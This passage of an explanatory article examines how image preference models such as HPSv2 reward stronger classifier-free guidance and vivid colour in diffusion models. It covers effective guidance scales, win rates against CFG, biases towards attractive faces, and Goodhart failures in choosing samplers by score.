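The researchers then scored images for 100 prompts over the same range. Besides HPSv2, they used ImageReward, PickScore, the CLIP score and an aesthetic predictor, which rates an image's appeal without using the prompt. According to the caption of their graph, every metric except PickScore and the aesthetic predictor rises with γ. Their discussion nevertheless includes PickScore among the metrics that large scales strongly affect. Some of the averages they report for plain CFG help to explain the inconsistency:

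| γ | HPSv2 | ImageReward | CLIP score | PickScore | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.50 | 28.51 | 0.845 | 31.01 | 22.50 | 6.112 |
| 7.47 | 28.90 | 0.955 | 31.23 | 22.63 | 6.115 |
| 8.91 | 29.05 | 0.990 | 31.39 | 22.64 | 6.103 |
| 13.51 | 28.80 | 0.909 | 31.56 | 22.40 | 6.003 |
| 15.05 | 29.30 | 1.032 | 32.23 | 22.61 | 5.992 |

PickScore rises until about γ = 9 and is no higher after that, so it rewards a moderate increase in guidance but not a large one. Scores from all three preference models dip at γ = 13.51, which may be due to a different noise schedule, since the researchers ran these scales as comparisons for different methods. PickScore's training data could explain why it is less biased. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), which produced PickScore, collected people's votes on images made at varying guidance scales, so voters could reject overly strong guidance.

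Colour alone can raise the scores. *Guidance Matters* tested this by varying the saturation of 20 real photographs. HPSv2 and ImageReward scores each rose significantly with saturation for 14 of the 20. This is good evidence that the two models respond to colour itself, though it doesn't show how far beyond natural colours the effect continues.

Part of the rise in preference scores with γ is probably deserved, because stronger guidance also improves the match to the prompt. On GenEval, the object-detection test, plain CFG scored 55.8% at γ = 5.5 and between 56.1% and 59.6% at eight higher scales. On another benchmark, raising γ from 5.5 to 10 increased the prompt-match score from 0.564 to 0.594 and reduced the diversity score from 0.440 to 0.404. Preference models can detect only the improvement in prompt match.

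The effect also depends on the generator. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, HPSv2 rose only from 28.43 at γ = 4.5 to 28.53 at γ = 9.57, while ImageReward and PickScore fell slightly.

### The effective guidance scale

If more guidance raises the scores, a new guidance method can appear to improve on CFG simply by guiding more strongly. *Guidance Matters* tests for this by measuring how far each method moves the prediction along CFG's difference term. Write u for the unconditional prediction, Δ for the difference term and g for the method's guided prediction. The effective guidance scale at one step is the length of the projection of g − u onto Δ, in units of Δ:

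effective γ = ⟨g − u, Δ⟩ / ⟨Δ, Δ⟩

For plain CFG, g − u is γΔ, so the formula returns γ. For another method, suppose that Δ = (0.03, 0.04) and g − u = (0.20, 0.35). Then

⟨g − u, Δ⟩ = 0.20 × 0.03 + 0.35 × 0.04 = 0.020
⟨Δ, Δ⟩ = 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.0025

and the effective scale is 8. CFG at γ = 8 would move the prediction by (0.24, 0.32). The remainder, (−0.04, 0.03), is at right angles to Δ, and no choice of γ could produce it.

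The researchers average this scale over all sampling steps and run plain CFG at the average. For each method, they then compute a win rate, the share of prompts for which a preference model scores the method's image above CFG's, once with CFG at the usual scale and once with CFG at the average effective scale. If the second win rate is much lower, stronger guidance could account for much of the apparent improvement.

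The average is a crude match because guidance does more harm at high noise levels than later on, so two samplers with the same average can cause different amounts of damage. The researchers found that the effective scale does vary over the steps, and differently for each method.

### Eight methods compared with stronger CFG

They applied the test to eight methods on Stable Diffusion XL, where their usual scale was 5.5. Each of the last two columns gives two HPSv2 win rates, first against CFG at 5.5 and then against CFG at the effective scale. The effective scales are for the 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts.

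| Method | Effective γ | 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts | 3,200 HPD prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 13.51 | 90% → 74% | 91% → 72% |
| CFG++ | 8.91 | 82% → 68% | 83% → 66% |
| Self-attention guidance | 8.14 | 75% → 59% | 80% → 64% |
| Transcendent diffusion guidance | 8.27 | 62% → 48% | 67% → 47% |
| Perturbed-attention guidance | 5.98 | 61% → 48% | 68% → 65% |
| Smoothed energy guidance | 6.10 | 60% → 56% | 70% → 66% |
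| FreeU | 7.47 | 52% → 42% | 63% → 50% |
| Adaptive projected guidance | 15.05 | 20% → 20% | 18% → 19% |

With only 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the last column is more reliable. Four methods lose 16 to 20 points in that column, and FreeU loses about 12. The other three change by 5 points or less, so the abstract's claim that all the methods suffer severely is overstated.

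Z-Sampling denoises with normal guidance, adds noise back with weaker guidance, and denoises again. The gap between the two scales acts as extra guidance, which accounts for much of the method's strength. Z-Sampling still wins 74% of comparisons against CFG run at the same effective scale, which the researchers take as a sign of a real improvement. But its average HPSv2 score is 29.31, almost the same as the 29.30 that plain CFG reaches at γ = 15.05. A stricter test would compare each method with CFG at whichever scale scores best. The remaining advantage could also come from some other bias in HPSv2, since the win rates are based on it too.

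Adaptive projected guidance (APG), which removes the part of the difference term that adds contrast, does worst. Its effective scale of about 15 is close to its nominal scale, so removing that part weakens the guidance only slightly. APG and CFG at 15.05 therefore apply about equally strong guidance along the difference term. Although APG is designed to avoid the oversaturation, HPSv2 scores its image higher than the CFG image for only 20% of the prompts.

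The comparison with CFG at 5.5 is less certain. APG's average HPSv2 score is 28.70, higher than CFG's 28.51, which is hard to reconcile with a win rate of 20%. The table of averages also repeats the Pick-a-Pic figures as the HPD figures, so it contains at least one mistake. The averages and the win rate agree in the comparison with CFG at 15.05.

The newer HPSv3 has a milder form of the bias. Z-Sampling's win rate falls from 79% to 67% under HPSv3, and APG wins 39% of the time against CFG at the effective scale. A scorer that fails to detect some damage would tend to understate the decline that He and colleagues measured, so the bias doesn't undermine their finding.

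### A method tuned to the metric

The researchers designed transcendent diffusion guidance to show how easily a method can raise the scores. It replaces half of the prompt's tokens with blanks, makes a third prediction from this weakened prompt, and guides away from both the weakened and the unconditional predictions. The setting β divides the guidance between the two directions, and the setting g multiplies the guidance scale.

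Both settings came from a grid search for the highest HPSv2 win rate over CFG. The best multiplier was 1.8, which turns a nominal scale of 5.5 into 9.9. The measured effective scale was lower, at 8.27, because the two directions are only partly aligned. On the HPD prompts, the method won 67% of comparisons against CFG at 5.5 but 47% against CFG at the effective scale, so by HPSv2 scores it did no better than CFG with a higher γ.

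### Sampling and selection

Sampling the astronaut image at γ = 20 uses only the denoiser. The preference model, HPSv2, scores images in a separate step, so its errors cannot have caused the oversaturation.

A preference model can be used to compare settings or methods by their average scores and keep the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-n sampling applied to settings instead of images. The search uses no gradients and may cover only a few options, but the choice affects every image the generator makes afterwards. If the winner scores well because of the scorer's errors, choosing it is exploitation by selection.

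Testing on more prompts makes such exploitation more reliable, because averaging reduces random errors in the scores but not the bias they share. Suppose that images at two guidance scales are equally good, but the scorer overrates those at the higher scale by 0.3 on average. If individual scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, an image from the higher scale outscores one from the lower scale 58% of the time. When scores are averaged over 100 images from each scale, the higher scale has the better average 98% of the time.

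Reward models also select images outside research papers. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists their uses in image generation, which include filtering training images and choosing the best of several outputs. If a filter favours oversaturated images, a generator trained on the filtered set could produce oversaturated images even at low γ.

### Would people object to the colours?

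Selecting a high γ is exploitation only if the images are worse than their scores imply. The evidence of damage in *Guidance Matters* consists of example images and automatic measures, and the paper contains no human study. On MS-COCO captions, for instance, raising γ from 5.5 to 8.99 increased HPSv2 from 28.73 to 29.28 but worsened FID from 13.56 to 16.07.

FID is a poor substitute for human judgement here. In a human evaluation with MS-COCO captions, *Pick-a-Pic* found that rankings by PickScore correlated with people's preferences at 0.917 and rankings by FID at −0.900, so people mostly preferred the generators with worse FIDs. The higher FID at γ = 8.99 may reflect lost variety, as with GLIDE, or a departure from the look of ordinary photographs that doesn't bother people.

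People may even like the stronger colours, in which case the preference model's scores reflect a real preference. *Guidance Matters* acknowledges that people often enjoy vivid colours, citing *The effects of color and saturation on the enjoyment of real-life images* (Lin, Mottaghi and Shams, 2023). In one experiment, 33 students rated 400 photographs on a scale from −100 to 100, in their original colours and at half the saturation. Pleasant photographs averaged 30.8 in the original colours and 29.0 at half saturation. The difference is small, and the study did not test colours stronger than the originals. Lin, Mottaghi and Shams expect higher saturation to help only "within a reasonable range" that leaves the image looking natural.

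Other research also suggests that the preference has a limit. *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* cites studies in which people preferred more saturated colours unless the colours were "too vivid", and one in which people liked slightly more colourful pictures better than the originals. In *Contextual decoupling in color preference*, a study of interiors rather than pictures, people rated the highest colour intensity below several moderate levels.

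Human approval therefore probably rises with γ at first and then falls, as it did for GLIDE. HPSv2 would match human preferences only until approval starts to fall, and nobody has shown where that happens for Stable Diffusion XL. In the astronaut example, most of the rise in the HPSv2 score comes between γ = 5.5 and 10, where people might well prefer the higher-guidance images too. The simplest test would be to show people pairs of images made at γ = 5.5, 10, 15 and 20 from the same prompt and starting noise, and compare their choices with the HPSv2 scores.

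Scorer errors unrelated to colour could also favour strong guidance. Ba, Zhang and colleagues report in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) that preference models built on CLIP and a similar network wrongly give low scores to richly detailed images. Strong guidance tends to simplify compositions, so its images might score higher by comparison, though this has not been tested.

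### Attractive faces

Faces provide an example of a bias that preference models share with people. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, for an attractive face. They then blurred the result and had the much newer GPT-Image-2 restore it as an unattractive face. The older model's image had misshapen irises, unnatural teeth and overly smooth skin, while the newer one's had no obvious flaws. With the neutral caption "a photo of a face", the flawed image scored higher on all four preference models:

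| Preference model | Attractive face with flaws | Unattractive face without obvious flaws |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| PickScore | 20.52 | 20.03 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| MPS | 9.23 | 7.55 |

This is a single pair, but Mannering and colleagues also edited 100 face images to strengthen or weaken each of 40 attributes. Attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score in four of the five preference models, with correlations from 0.49 for MPS to 0.68 for HPSv2.1. For ImageReward, the fifth model, its correlation was only 0.30. The edits may have changed other things, including image quality. On unedited photographs, the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score was weaker, at 0.35.

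Human raters showed the same tendency. In one study, 47 participants ranked sets of four faces. They believed all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other real face, even when asked to judge only image quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced those ratings.

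Optimization can make this bias override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues prompted the generator PixArt-α with "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score, which rose from 0.284 to 0.348. A separate network that predicts attractiveness from 0 to 1 rated the faces at 0.15 before the adjustment and 0.87 after, so the higher-scoring images were the opposite of what the prompt requested.

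The same kind of optimization can change other features that the prompt doesn't specify. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that after optimization with HPS or ImageReward as the scorer, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black people as showing White people.

### The four questions

Choosing γ or a guidance method by its average preference score optimizes against the preference model, even though sampling at a high γ does not. For example, the grid search behind transcendent diffusion guidance directly maximized the HPSv2 win rate.

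HPSv2 rises with γ on Stable Diffusion XL, but the evidence that the images get worse is incomplete. FID worsens and the aesthetic predictor falls slightly, from 6.11 to 5.99, but no independent human judges compared the images. The optimized faces are a clearer case because the score rose while the images began to contradict the prompt.

A perfect preference model would end exploitation by selection, because its scores would peak at the guidance scale that people like best. Images at γ = 20 would be just as oversaturated, but nobody would have a reason to choose them. If people dislike the scales that HPSv2 scores highest, choosing those scales is a Goodhart failure in the narrow sense. To the extent that the bias towards attractive faces comes from the voters, a model that predicted their votes perfectly would reproduce it, so it is a Goodhart failure only in the broad sense. Better instructions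 for voters would reduce this bias more than a more accurate model would.

APG, a different sampler, can remove much of the oversaturation without any change to the preference model. But anyone who used HPSv2 scores to choose between APG and CFG at the same guidance scale would choose CFG and keep the oversaturated images.
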